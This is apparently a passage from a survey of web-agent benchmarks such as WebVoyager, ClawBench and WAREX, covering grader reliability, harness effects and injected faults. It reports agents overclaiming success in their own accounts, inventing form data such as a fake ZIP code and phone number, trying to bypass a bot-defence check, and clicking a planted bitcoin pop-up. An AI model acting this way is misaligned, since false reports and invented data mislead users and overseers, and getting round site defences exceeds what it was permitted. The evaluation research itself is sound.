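Xue and colleagues attribute the high scores on WebVoyager to flaws in its tasks and grader. The benchmark covers only 15 sites. Its tasks include some adapted from Mind2Web and others that a language model wrote in the same style, and many need hardly any navigation. Its automatic judge also passed attempts that human graders would have marked as failures.

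To see how easy the tasks were, they built an agent that could only type one query into Google, open a result and look for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, where it solved almost half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones. Because the agent was the same both times, this is good evidence that the tasks account for much of the difference.

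Stronger agents show a similar drop. The developers of Fara-7B, a small web agent, tested seven agents on both benchmarks with a limit of 100 steps, and Yang and colleagues reprint the scores:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 32.9 |
| o3 | 79.3% | 55.4% | 23.9 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 39.4 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 58.3% | 12.6 |
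| GLM-4.1V-9B | 66.8% | 33.9% | 32.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 31.3% | 35.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 34.6% | 30.5 |

Both benchmarks use live websites, but their scores differ by about 30 points on average, almost three times the mean score gap between WebHarbor's replicas and live sites. The two comparisons use different agents, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the choice of tasks can matter more than whether the websites are real.

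WebVoyager predicts agents' ranking on Online-Mind2Web somewhat better than it predicts their scores. The correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.72 by Pearson's $r$ and 0.54 by Spearman's $\rho$, and the MMRV is 0.085 when Online-Mind2Web is treated as the more realistic test. Most of the ranking reversals are between agents within about 3 points of each other on Online-Mind2Web. In the only serious reversal, Fara-7B was 2.6 points ahead of OpenAI's model on WebVoyager but 24 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web.

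Each benchmark has its own standard judge, so grading may explain part of these differences. The gap is smaller for recent models. *HyWe* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 85.1% on WebVoyager and 74.7% on Online-Mind2Web, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 77.8% and 68.9%. The gap must narrow somewhat as agents approach 100% on both benchmarks.

### WebJudge

People can't check every run that a developer makes, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic grader, WebJudge. They had noticed two weaknesses in WebVoyager's judge. It reads the agent's final answer, and an agent that wrongly reports success can mislead it. It also receives every screenshot, and Operator sometimes produced more than 100 of them. WebJudge uses a language model in three steps:

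1. It reads the task and lists the explicit requirements. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and a minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores it from 1 to 5 for how much it bears on those requirements. Only screenshots with a score of at least 3 go on to the next step.
3. It reads the task, the requirements, the remaining screenshots and a log of the agent's actions, and returns "success" or "failure". It doesn't see the agent's final answer.

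The instructions for the last step are strict. If the task asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the filter to under $25, the attempt fails. An attempt also usually fails if the agent types all the requirements into the search box instead of using the site's filters for them, because a search can't guarantee that every result meets the requirements.

With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of verdicts, averaged over the six agents. Its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 points on average. The second figure is smaller because some mistakes cancel out. Let $f$ be the share of all attempts that the judge wrongly fails and $p$ the share that it wrongly passes. Then

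$$\text{agreement} = 1 - f - p, \qquad \text{judge's score} - \text{human score} = p - f.$$

WebJudge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 82.3% of Claude 3.7's attempts, and it put the success rate at 47.3%, compared with 56.3% from people. If $f$ is the share of attempts WebJudge wrongly failed and $p$ is the share it wrongly passed, then $f + p = 17.7\%$ and $f - p = 9.0\%$, which gives $f \approx 13.3\%$ and $p \approx 4.3\%$. Out of 300 attempts, WebJudge wrongly failed about 40 and wrongly passed about 13.

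The equations also show how far off a judge's score can be. An agreement of 85% allows an error of up to 15 points if all the mistakes go the same way, and later results came close to that. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) reported human and WebJudge scores for the same agents, which Steel.dev reproduces:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator n1 | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
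| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge marked three agents 12 to 14 points too low and Claude 4.5 about 4 points too high, which moved Claude 4.5 from last place to second. Because WebJudge wasn't equally strict with every agent, a developer can't rely on its scores to compare these agents.

Agreement rates can also flatter a judge. Agent-E failed 72% of its tasks, so a judge that failed every attempt without looking would have agreed with people 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

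$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}.$$

Here $A$ is the actual agreement and $A_c$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each side passes an attempt. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For Operator, people passed 61.3% of attempts and WebJudge 58.3%, so

$$A_c = 0.613 \times 0.583 + 0.387 \times 0.417 \approx 0.52.$$

The actual agreement of 83.7% then gives a kappa of about 0.66.

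WebJudge did worse on two newer collections of human-graded attempts. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports kappas of 0.44 and 0.26 for WebJudge, and 0.31 and 0.13 for WebVoyager's judge. A new judge from the same project reached 0.64 and 0.58. Giving the older judges a stronger model, GPT-5.2, helped only a little, so their design seems to be the main problem. The 85% figure comes from tests on the agents and tasks of early 2025, so a developer who relies on WebJudge today needs to check its verdicts against human grades again.

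Scripts aren't always a safer choice than language-model judges. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 such judges and found that none was best on every benchmark, but that scripts tend to undercount successes. In its WebArena results, which Xue and colleagues reprint, people passed 55.1% of Claude 3.7's attempts, while the benchmark's own scripts passed 30.8%. In this case, the grader made the mocked environment's score too low.

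A smaller experiment found lower agreement between machine judges and people. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) asked people to submit their own tasks, watch two agents attempt each one on the open web, and vote for the better agent or a tie. On 25 of these comparisons, GPT-4o made the same choice as the original voter 68% of the time, and o4-mini 58%. These figures aren't directly comparable with WebJudge's 85%, because a judge choosing among three options will agree by chance less often than one choosing between success and failure, and because the standard error with 25 cases is about 9 points.

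Anupam and colleagues conclude that there is a sizable gap between machine judges and people, but their own data make this less clear. When they asked new people to judge the same comparisons, the majority agreed with the original voter only 63.2% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did. Once they removed ties, the majority agreed with the original voter every time, so people mostly disagreed about when to call a tie. A fair comparison would also need GPT-4o's agreement rate without ties.

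### The same benchmark under fixed rules

Developers also ran WebVoyager in different ways, which weakens its published scores. Akkil and colleagues had two people go through all 643 tasks and compared the procedures behind the published results. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, although many were merely difficult. They then had people recheck attempts that their automatic grader had marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it had passed, so corrections could only raise the score. The developers of another agent, Skyvern, changed a search for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

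Dropping tasks can't explain most of Browser Use's high score. Its 89% on the remaining 588 tasks is about 523 successes, so it would still have scored 81% if all 55 dropped tasks had counted as failures. The easy tasks and one-sided checking probably contributed more to the score.

Emergence WebVoyager is a revised version of WebVoyager with 535 tasks and fixed rules. Each task names the website the agent must use, and finding the answer elsewhere counts as a failure. A script fills in dates a set number of days ahead, because more than 75 of the original tasks had dates that would expire. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and testers may repeat an attempt after an outage but not after a mistake by the agent. Two people grade each attempt against written criteria, and they agreed 95.9% of the time.

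Under these rules Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original benchmark. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com, so an average over 15 sites would have been a poor predictor for a travel company.

The 18-point drop is partly due to harder tasks, not only to the stricter rules. Akkil and colleagues judged that about 15% of the original tasks hardly needed a web agent, and about 10% of the new set needs deeper reasoning or longer navigation. If Operator had passed all of those easy tasks and failed all of the harder ones, it would have passed $(87-15)/85 \approx 85\%$ of the other original tasks and $68.6/90 \approx 76\%$ of the other new ones. Even then, 8 or 9 points would be left to explain by the stricter rules, human grading, changes to the websites and whatever tasks OpenAI had left out.

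Most of the team works at Emergence AI, which makes Agent-E, a competitor of Operator. But the Fara-7B developers got a similar result when they tested OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a developer version of the model behind Operator. It scored 70.9% on WebVoyager, much closer to 68.6% than to 87%.

### Whether live scores are comparable

Some of WebVoyager's problems also affect other live benchmarks. *WebHarbor*'s live tests ran into bot detection and outdated tasks, and any live benchmark has to handle sites that vary with the visitor's location. ESPN's homepage may show or hide ice hockey by country, and visitors in the EU have to deal with cookie banners.

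Repairing outdated tasks also changes the test. The maintainers of Online-Mind2Web promise to replace broken tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but agents from 2025 and 2026 may not have faced the same 300 tasks. WebVoyager has no such maintenance, so each developer decides which tasks to remove. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) puts current agents at about 85% to 90% on filtered subsets of WebVoyager tasks that still work.

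GPT-5's scores on Online-Mind2Web range from 32.0% to 57.7%. A Princeton team's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, lists the team's measurements of 42.3% in the SeeAct harness and 32.0% in another. Yang and colleagues list 41.9% for a version given a text outline of each page and a limit of 30 steps, and 57.7% for the version in the table above, which is given labelled screenshots and a limit of 100 steps. Harnesses, step limits, judges and dates all varied, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the differences.

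In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores answer different questions. To find out which of two models is better, an evaluator must keep everything else the same, including the harness, judge, budget and environment. This is difficult on a live website, where one model may encounter a broken page that the other doesn't. A company choosing between two finished products wants the harness to count, since it will be buying that too, and can test them under live conditions. A third kind of test deliberately changes the conditions for one model or product to see whether its results hold up.

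Their example is BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard research questions that agents answer by searching the live web. An agent may fail on BrowseComp because the search engine didn't return the right page that day. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents that every agent searches, so its results are better evidence about the models. But Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed collection alone can't measure how an agent copes when search results change.

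The distinction weakens the case against live tests, since a buyer needs to know how a product copes with blocking and changing pages. It doesn't justify comparing scores from different months, countries and graders, as WebVoyager's published results encouraged people to do. A buyer would learn more by running two products on the same tasks in the same week, from the same country and with the same CAPTCHA policy, and repeating each task several times.

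Even with better evaluation procedures, a score of 97% on Online-Mind2Web would be weak evidence that an agent can place an order or submit an application, because most of the benchmark's tasks are lookups.

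## ClawBench: purchases, bookings and applications on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the orders, bookings and applications that Online-Mind2Web mostly leaves out. It has 153 such tasks on 144 live websites and blocks the final request so that no order or application goes through. In the first results, from April 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the most of any model tested, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, although both score between 65% and 75% on OSWorld and WebArena. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong performance on existing benchmarks doesn't transfer to everyday tasks on the web. However, in later runs of the same tasks with a different harness, the two models completed 56.9% and 25.5%.

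### Blocking the last request

ClawBench lets the agent use the real site and blocks only the request that would make the action final. A person first completes each task in the test browser, finds that request in the network traffic, and records its address, type and required fields. During a test, software attached to the browser compares outgoing requests with this description. When a request matches, the software saves the request's contents, blocks it and ends the run.

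One task asks for a Doodle poll to schedule a five-person meeting, with four possible one-hour slots and an invitation to the other four people. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 completed it like this:

1. The agent starts with an empty browser profile, a new email account and files about a fictional user, Alex Green of Toronto. The files contain an address, a phone number, financial details and a CV. The instructions authorise the agent to do whatever the task requires and tell it not to ask for confirmation.
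2. It opens Doodle, enters the email address and a title, and sets the length to 60 minutes.
3. It starts moving through the calendar a week at a time, decides that this will take too long, switches to the month view and picks four slots between 7 and 10 April.
4. It creates an account and submits the poll. The browser sends Doodle's scheduling service a request with the details, and the interceptor saves and blocks it.

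The run took about four and a half minutes. Agents have 30 minutes per task, and a run also ends after five minutes without an action. The people who recorded the reference runs needed a median of 266 seconds.

In tasks that require payment, the request description is deliberately written never to match anything, according to the project's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench*. One example is an Uber Eats order for one Pad Thai with the note "no peanuts". The agent has only a fake card, so the payment fails and the interceptor has no final order to save.

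The results therefore depend less on the intercepted requests than the design suggests. Over 1,224 runs by eight models, the interceptor caught a final request 111 times. The average success rate was 17.6%, or about 215 passes, so at least 104 passes, or almost half, came from runs with no intercepted request. For those passes, the verdict rests on a judge's reading of the recording.

### Comparing the agent with a person

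The judge is a Claude Code agent. It compares recordings of the tested agent's run and a person's run on the same task, including screenshots, clicks, keystrokes and network traffic, and decides whether the tested agent filled in the right fields and reached an equivalent end point. An independent check is necessary because agents don't reliably judge their own success. In *WebPageBench* (2026), four models in one harness reported finishing at least 99% of their tasks, but the logs showed that they had finished only about 70% to 78%.

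The ClawBench judge agreed with people on 85% to 93% of verdicts. As with WebJudge, such figures make the judge look more reliable than it is when most runs fail, as GPT-5.4's did. Zhang and colleagues also revised the judge's instructions one disagreement at a time until its verdict matched the human one, so it may do worse on runs unlike those used for the revisions.

The human recording supplies details that the instruction leaves out, but it can also lead the judge to reject a valid alternative. One task asks for a Big Mac and a 20-piece McNuggets on DoorDash. Sonnet 4.6 put those items in the cart, but the judge objected that it had chosen a 20-piece item instead of two boxes of ten. The agent never completed the checkout, so the run would have failed anyway. He and colleagues saw the same problem in Mind2Web, which treats only one path as correct.

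The judge also passed work that a user would probably reject. On Insurify, an American site for car insurance quotes, Qwen 3.5 entered Alex Green's Toronto postcode. When the site rejected it, the agent entered a New York ZIP code instead and continued through about 40 screens. The judge passed the run, although New York quotes are useless to a driver in Toronto. The task itself was a poor fit for this user. In another run that passed, Sonnet 4.6 gave the charity Make-A-Wish an invented phone number.

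A newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms relies less on the human recording. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* explains that the first stage of scoring checks whether the agent's final request matches the description, and that in the second a language model decides whether the request's contents fulfil the instruction. Ecosyste.ms lists results under two sets of rules for the second stage. The lenient rules pass a request unless it contradicts the instruction, while the strict rules fail it if there is any ambiguity.

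| Model, in the Hermes harness | Request matched | Passed, lenient | Passed, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6% | 44.6% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 35.4% | 18.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.5% | 34.6% | 17.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The strict rules cut the four models' scores by about half or more but didn't change their ranking. The figures don't show how many of the ambiguous requests were wrong.

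### The same tasks in two harnesses

Zhang and colleagues ran every model in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. The April version of their paper covers seven models, and a later version drops Kimi K2.5 and adds Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. By late May, the benchmark's developers had also run six models in another framework, Hermes, on the same 153 tasks with the original grading rules.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
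|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 10% | |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.7% | 17.6% |

(The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro follows from the average over the eight models.)

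All four models that ran in both harnesses scored 12 to 24 points higher in Hermes. For Sonnet 4.6 the gain is more than four standard errors, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. The harness is the most likely cause, though it isn't clear from the published results which part of it made the difference. Some websites may have changed between the two sets of runs, but changes to 144 unrelated sites are unlikely to have raised scores this much.

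The four models rank in the same order in both harnesses, which gives some support for using ClawBench to rank models. The order may not be as consistent with other models or harnesses. *How good is your harness?* statistically separated the effects of model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that choosing the best harness improved scores about as much as choosing the best model. It also found that some harnesses suited some models better than others. *WebPageBench* found that the best harness for web tasks also depends on the model.

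On the newer ClawBench tasks, GLM-5.1 passed 45 of 130 in Hermes but none in OpenClaw, where it didn't produce a single matching request. Its predecessor, GLM-5, passed 24.2% of the original tasks in OpenClaw, so a faulty setup seems more likely than a complete lack of ability. The records may also contain errors, since TIGER-Lab's leaderboard page lists a model called Owl Alpha in OpenClaw at 48.46% matched and 18.46% passed, and Ecosyste.ms has the same figures, rounded, for an early GLM-5.1 result in Hermes.

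The Hermes runs also change how to interpret another often-repeated result, that all eight models failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks. At least one model solved each of the other 85. Opus 4.6 then completed 94 tasks in Hermes, so at least nine of the 68 were possible for an agent.

### Why the agents failed

Zhang and colleagues read 26 failed runs by Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in OpenClaw, and labelled the causes, sometimes giving a run more than one label.

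| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or other defence against bots | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions in a runaway loop | 3 |
| Made up information for a form | 2 |

Bot defences were the most common barrier, stopping agents on sites including Zillow, Indeed, ZipRecruiter and Instacart. Job applications went especially badly, with one success in 48 attempts by six models in OpenClaw. Other sites required a one-time code or billing details already on file.

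These barriers stop agents regardless of skill, but how often they appear depends on the setup. Agents in ClawBench left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and never moved the mouse. They also started with no cookies or browsing history. People could complete the tasks from the same empty profile, so the profile alone didn't make them impossible. An agent working in a customer's own logged-in browser might meet fewer obstacles.

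ClawBench passes an agent that completes every step correctly until it reaches phone verification, but fails one that can't get past a CAPTCHA, which is a similar barrier. The rules also require the agent to try to solve the CAPTCHA. Some developers might want their agent to accept that the site doesn't admit automated visitors and stop, but ClawBench would fail an agent that did so.

An agent's reaction to a barrier can still show good or bad judgment. When asked to apply for a rental apartment on Zillow, GLM-5 met a "press and hold" test, correctly identified it as a defence against bots and tried several ways around it. It then searched another rental site and went idle without applying. An agent that reported the problem and stopped would have served the user better.

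In seven of the 26 failures, Sonnet 4.6 got close to the end but never submitted. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a failure to commit, but in their main example the benchmark itself probably cut the agent off. The agent had put a cleanser and a serum in its basket at Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop, and was typing the street address when the recording stopped, 173 seconds into the run. The shop's page had sent a draft order with the street address, city and phone number still blank. This triggered the interceptor, which ends the run when it matches a request. There were no such false matches in the 153 human runs, but agents can trigger requests in a different order.

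The other six may be real cases of stopping short, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because the agent mistook a review page for a confirmation page. Testers could distinguish the two by replying "yes, go ahead" and seeing whether the agent finishes. ClawBench doesn't allow this exchange, so an assistant that always asked before spending its user's money would fail every purchase, even though many users would want it to ask.

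GPT-5.4 mostly failed much earlier. In at least half of its OpenClaw runs the browser sent no requests, which means the agent never opened the website. It could have refused the task, decided that it lacked some information, or run into a technical fault, and the run statistics don't distinguish between these. A fixed unwillingness to do such tasks seems unlikely, because the same model passed almost four times as many in Hermes. The runs without requests also don't fully explain its low OpenClaw score. If they made up exactly half of the total, leaving them out would raise the score to only about 13%.

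Agents show the limits of their ability most clearly when they get stuck in loops or choose the wrong product. On the Doodle task, Gemini 3 Flash sent a badly formed command and got an error. It then kept adding the word "Inner" to the name of the button it was trying to click, and got the same error in 125 of its 163 turns. GPT-5.4 got stuck on the Doodle calendar too, tried about a dozen scripts to get around it, then gave up and offered to use another scheduling site.

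Slowness is harder to classify. GLM-5 ran out of time in 48% of its runs, and its successful runs took a median of 18 minutes. Some of its failed runs might have passed with a longer limit, and a user who isn't in a hurry could allow more time.

### Whether skill in mocked environments transfers

Sonnet 4.6 scored 65–75% on OSWorld and WebArena but 33.3% on ClawBench, which uses different websites, tasks, harnesses and graders. With the Hermes harness, its ClawBench score was only 8 to 18 points below its range on the mocked benchmarks, instead of 32 to 42. For GPT-5.4, the gap was still 40 to 50 points.

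*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a better comparison because one team ran the same model, Sonnet 4.6, as a browser agent on both mocked and live sites. The agent completed 60.5% of 258 WebArena tasks and 32.9% of 152 ClawBench tasks, which is still a gap of almost 28 points.

ClawBench still uses harder kinds of tasks than WebArena. Agents often have to register an account, find details in a user's files and complete long forms on a site they have never used. WebArena also has tasks that change a site's state, but only on a handful of sites. Even on a private server, a copy of Insurify's 40 screens would probably be harder for agents than many WebArena tasks.

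GPT-5.4 scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web and 6.5% or 25.5% on ClawBench. Both benchmarks use live websites, so running on the live web can't explain the difference by itself. The tasks, harness and grader also differed.

To test how much instructions could help, Jiang and colleagues also gave the agent short written guides to the procedure, the checks to make along the way and the evidence that the task was finished. Its score rose to 81.4% on WebArena and 68.4% on ClawBench, which narrowed the gap to 13 points. The agent completed 104 of the 152 live tasks with the guides, so barriers could have made at most 48 of them impossible for it.

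These gains overstate what the agent could do on an unfamiliar task. The ClawBench guides drew on the task descriptions, human demonstrations and the judge's grading rules, and each run received a guide matched to its task or type of site. An ordinary user wouldn't have such a guide. The results show that the agent could operate many of these sites once it knew the steps, but not that it could work out the steps itself.

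The sample of 26 failures allows a rough estimate of how much bot defences lowered Sonnet 4.6's score in OpenClaw. If they caused 8 in 26 of all its failures, and every one of those runs would otherwise have succeeded, its score would rise from 33.3% to about 54% without them. Counting the near misses as passes too would raise it to at most 72%, which is inside the mocked range. The sample is small and the assumptions are generous, so the true figures are probably lower. Still, the calculation suggests that bot defences and unfinished submissions could account for much of the gap, without a general loss of skill on live sites.

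The mocked scores are also a poor guide to the difference between the two models. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both score between 65% and 75% on OSWorld and WebArena, so they are at most 10 points apart there, but Sonnet 4.6 led by 27 points on ClawBench in the OpenClaw harness and by 31 in Hermes. Two models are too few to measure a correlation, and both harnesses might suit Claude better.

Testers could now compare how agents perform the same state-changing tasks on replicas and on live websites. WebHarbor already has replicas with bookings and purchases, and ClawBench's interceptor could make it safe to run the same tasks on the original sites. If testers used one harness for both and recorded every CAPTCHA and blocked page separately, they could measure how much of the drop in success on live sites comes from those barriers and how much remains when the agent isn't blocked.

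## WAREX and TimeWarp: adding real-web faults to self-hosted sites

A live website differs from a mocked one in many ways, so a lower score on the live site doesn't show which difference caused the drop. Several teams have avoided this problem by keeping the tasks and the grader fixed and adding one difficulty at a time. Scores dropped by amounts ranging from about 2 points, when an agent had to log in by itself, to 40 points, when pages failed to load.

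### Faults between the agent and the site

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, inserted faults with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the website and handles all the traffic between them. It works like this:

1. The agent requests a page. The proxy decrypts the request and passes it on to the website.
2. The website sends back its normal response.
3. A script checks the response against the tester's rules, which set the type of fault and when it occurs, such as the first visit to a certain page or a few random moments in the task.
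4. The proxy passes the response on unchanged, delays it, or replaces it with something else.

Neither the agent nor the benchmark needs any changes. Scores were about the same with an idle proxy as with no proxy, so the proxy itself has little effect on them.

For a network error, the agent got a 10-second delay and an error page instead of the content. For a server error, it got a "500" message. Both faults were meant to be temporary, so a person would refresh the page. Kara and colleagues tested them on WebArena, on REAL's replicas and on WebVoyager's live sites. Each benchmark had a different agent, but all three agents used GPT-4o. The researchers then repeated the runs with an added instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

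| | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, a network error shortened the average run from 12.6 steps to 3.2, because the agent declared the task impossible and stopped. On WebVoyager, the average run instead grew from 17 steps to 24, so the agent there kept going without making progress. Server errors did less damage on WebVoyager because its harness goes to Google when a page fails, and the agent could continue from there.

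Telling the agent to refresh recovered nearly all of the loss on WebVoyager and 40% to 50% of it on WebArena. It made no clear difference on REAL, which has only 112 tasks. The number of tasks passed there fell from five to four with network errors and rose from eight to ten with server errors. The WebVoyager gain for server errors is uncertain because Kara and colleagues report it as 0.25% in one place and 11 points in another.

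Telling a model to retry doesn't guarantee that it will. Given the same instruction for both faults, Qwen2.5-VL reloaded pages on REAL 90 times after server errors and only twice after network errors. Training may work better than prompting. In the journal version of *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from faults and raised its recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms. That could mean a rise from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%.

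Slow-loading scripts can leave a page with missing images or buttons that don't work. Their effect on agents depended on the software that controlled the browser. Delays of more than 5 seconds hurt the WebArena and REAL agents, while the WebVoyager agent, which used different software, could handle delays of up to 30 seconds.

The proxy can also change a page's content. In one test on REAL, it added a pop-up offering free bitcoin, with a large green button that led to another website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. Some agents then tried to finish their shopping on the wrong site, and one searched there for a laptop. The agents usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups with a close button, so a benchmark with only harmless pop-ups would not reveal this weakness.

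### The same site in six designs

Websites also change their appearance. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) provides an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interchangeable designs. Only the front end changes between designs, while the articles, products and tasks stay the same. Designs 1 to 5 run from the early web to the present and are modelled on archived pages. Design 6 is a plain, tidy layout, which for the shop comes from WebShop, an earlier mocked store.

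A new design can change how an agent does a task as well as how the page looks. The oldest design of the encyclopedia site has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents. In design 5, the news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the shop shows pop-up advertisements.

The table shows success rates for some of the agents. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's contents and controls. In a labelled screenshot, each element the agent can use has a number.

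| Model and input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B, page code | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, labelled screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, labelled screenshot | 7.4% | 9.1% | 10.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% | 14.5% |

People completed 97% of the tasks in every design. Qwen3-VL's success rate varied by almost 19 points across designs when it used labelled screenshots, but by only 7 or 8 when it read text. Success rates for agents that read text generally varied by 4 to 8 points, and much of that could be chance. Each score comes from 103 goals with three attempts at each, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for a score near 25%. With that error, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 6 points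 between the best and worst scores on six equally difficult designs.

The comparison between designs 5 and 6 is more reliable for agents that read text or labelled screenshots and had no extra training on TimeWarp's tasks. Five such models used both kinds of text input, and in all ten cases they scored lower on design 5 than on design 6, by 5 points on average. (A sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, failed almost every task in every design.) The three models that used labelled screenshots scored an average of 7 points lower on design 5. However, Gemma 3 12B with plain screenshots did better on design 5 (10.7%) than on design 6 (8.1%), as did some of the agents with extra training. The comparison is still the most useful one for prediction because it resembles moving from a tidy mocked site to a cluttered modern one, whereas the 19-point spread depends on designs that few people still use.

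Ishmam and Marino also counted the goals that an agent reached in at least one design and missed in at least one other. For Qwen3 4B using the accessibility tree, this was 75% of the goals, and they attribute such failures to the design. But chance could produce the same figure. This agent's average success rate was 20.4%. If it had exactly that chance of success on every goal in every design, the expected share would be

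$$1 - 0.796^6 - 0.204^6 \approx 0.75.$$

Running the agent six times on a single design would show how many of these changes have nothing to do with the design.

Training on one design can make an agent worse on others. After training on design 1, Qwen3 4B improved from 22.0% to 23.0% on that design but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on design 5. A developer who trained and tested on the same frozen site would have seen only the 1-point gain. Training on designs 1 to 5 raised the score on design 6, which was left out of training, from 23.0% to 29.7%.

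### Pop-ups, failed clicks and logins

GPT-4o is now an old model, and the TimeWarp models are small. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, tested eight models that include Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran every task once on the clean sites and once under each of six conditions:

- distorted layouts, with rotated, resized or shifted elements
- clutter in the page code, such as hidden decoy elements
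- clicks and text entries that fail 35% of the time
- pop-up windows
- buttons that need a double-click, with a notice saying so
- buttons that need a double-click, with no notice

The score, which is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, averaged 53.9% on the clean sites, 43.0% with pop-ups and 26.2% with unannounced double-clicks. People passed every checkpoint in every condition and needed at most about three extra steps.

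The models' ranking on the clean sites mostly held under the ordinary difficulties (distorted layouts, cluttered code, failed actions and pop-ups), with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 for each. Some models swapped places, but the models in each swapped pair were at most 3.5 points apart in the new condition. The correlation fell to 0.79 for announced double-clicks and 0.73 for unannounced ones. GPT-5.2 was half a point ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on the clean sites but 10 points behind it when the double-clicks were announced, so the clean scores did not reflect a real difference in how well the two models adapt.

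Bai and colleagues also found that agents became worse at judging their own success. In the worst case, agents claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved. A company that relied on its agent's reports would therefore miss many of the extra failures.

Another difficulty that WebArena normally removes is logging in, which its software does automatically before the agent starts. *WebHarbor* switched this off for a subset of 226 tasks and put the username and password in the task instructions. All four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model did worse:

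| Version | Automatic login | Agent logs in | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.3% | 15.5% | 4 |
| Imitation training | 26.1% | 21.2% | 11 |
| Then practice on live sites | 20.4% | 16.8% | 8 |
| Or practice on replicas | 28.8% | 26.1% | 6 |

The four models ranked in the same order as before. Any one of the drops, which range from 1.8 to 4.9 points, is small enough to be chance, but all four models scored lower. The forum has only 26 of the tasks but accounts for 11 of the 29 lost passes. The model trained on replicas went from seven passes there to one. On the shop, two models did slightly better when they had to log in, which is probably luck.

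Logging in on a live site can be much harder than typing a known password. In ClawBench, some runs got stuck at login or sign-up.

### Sizes of the effects

Starting scores range from 12% to 54%, so the share of the starting score that agents lost is easier to compare than the number of percentage points. The values in the table are averages over the models in each experiment, except in the GPT-4o rows, which show the range across the three benchmarks.

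| Added difficulty | Agents | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter in the page code | Eight models | 53.9% | 49.8% | 7% |
| Logging in | Four 4B models | 23.2% | 19.9% | 14% |
| Actions that fail 35% of the time | Eight models | 53.9% | 46.1% | 14% |
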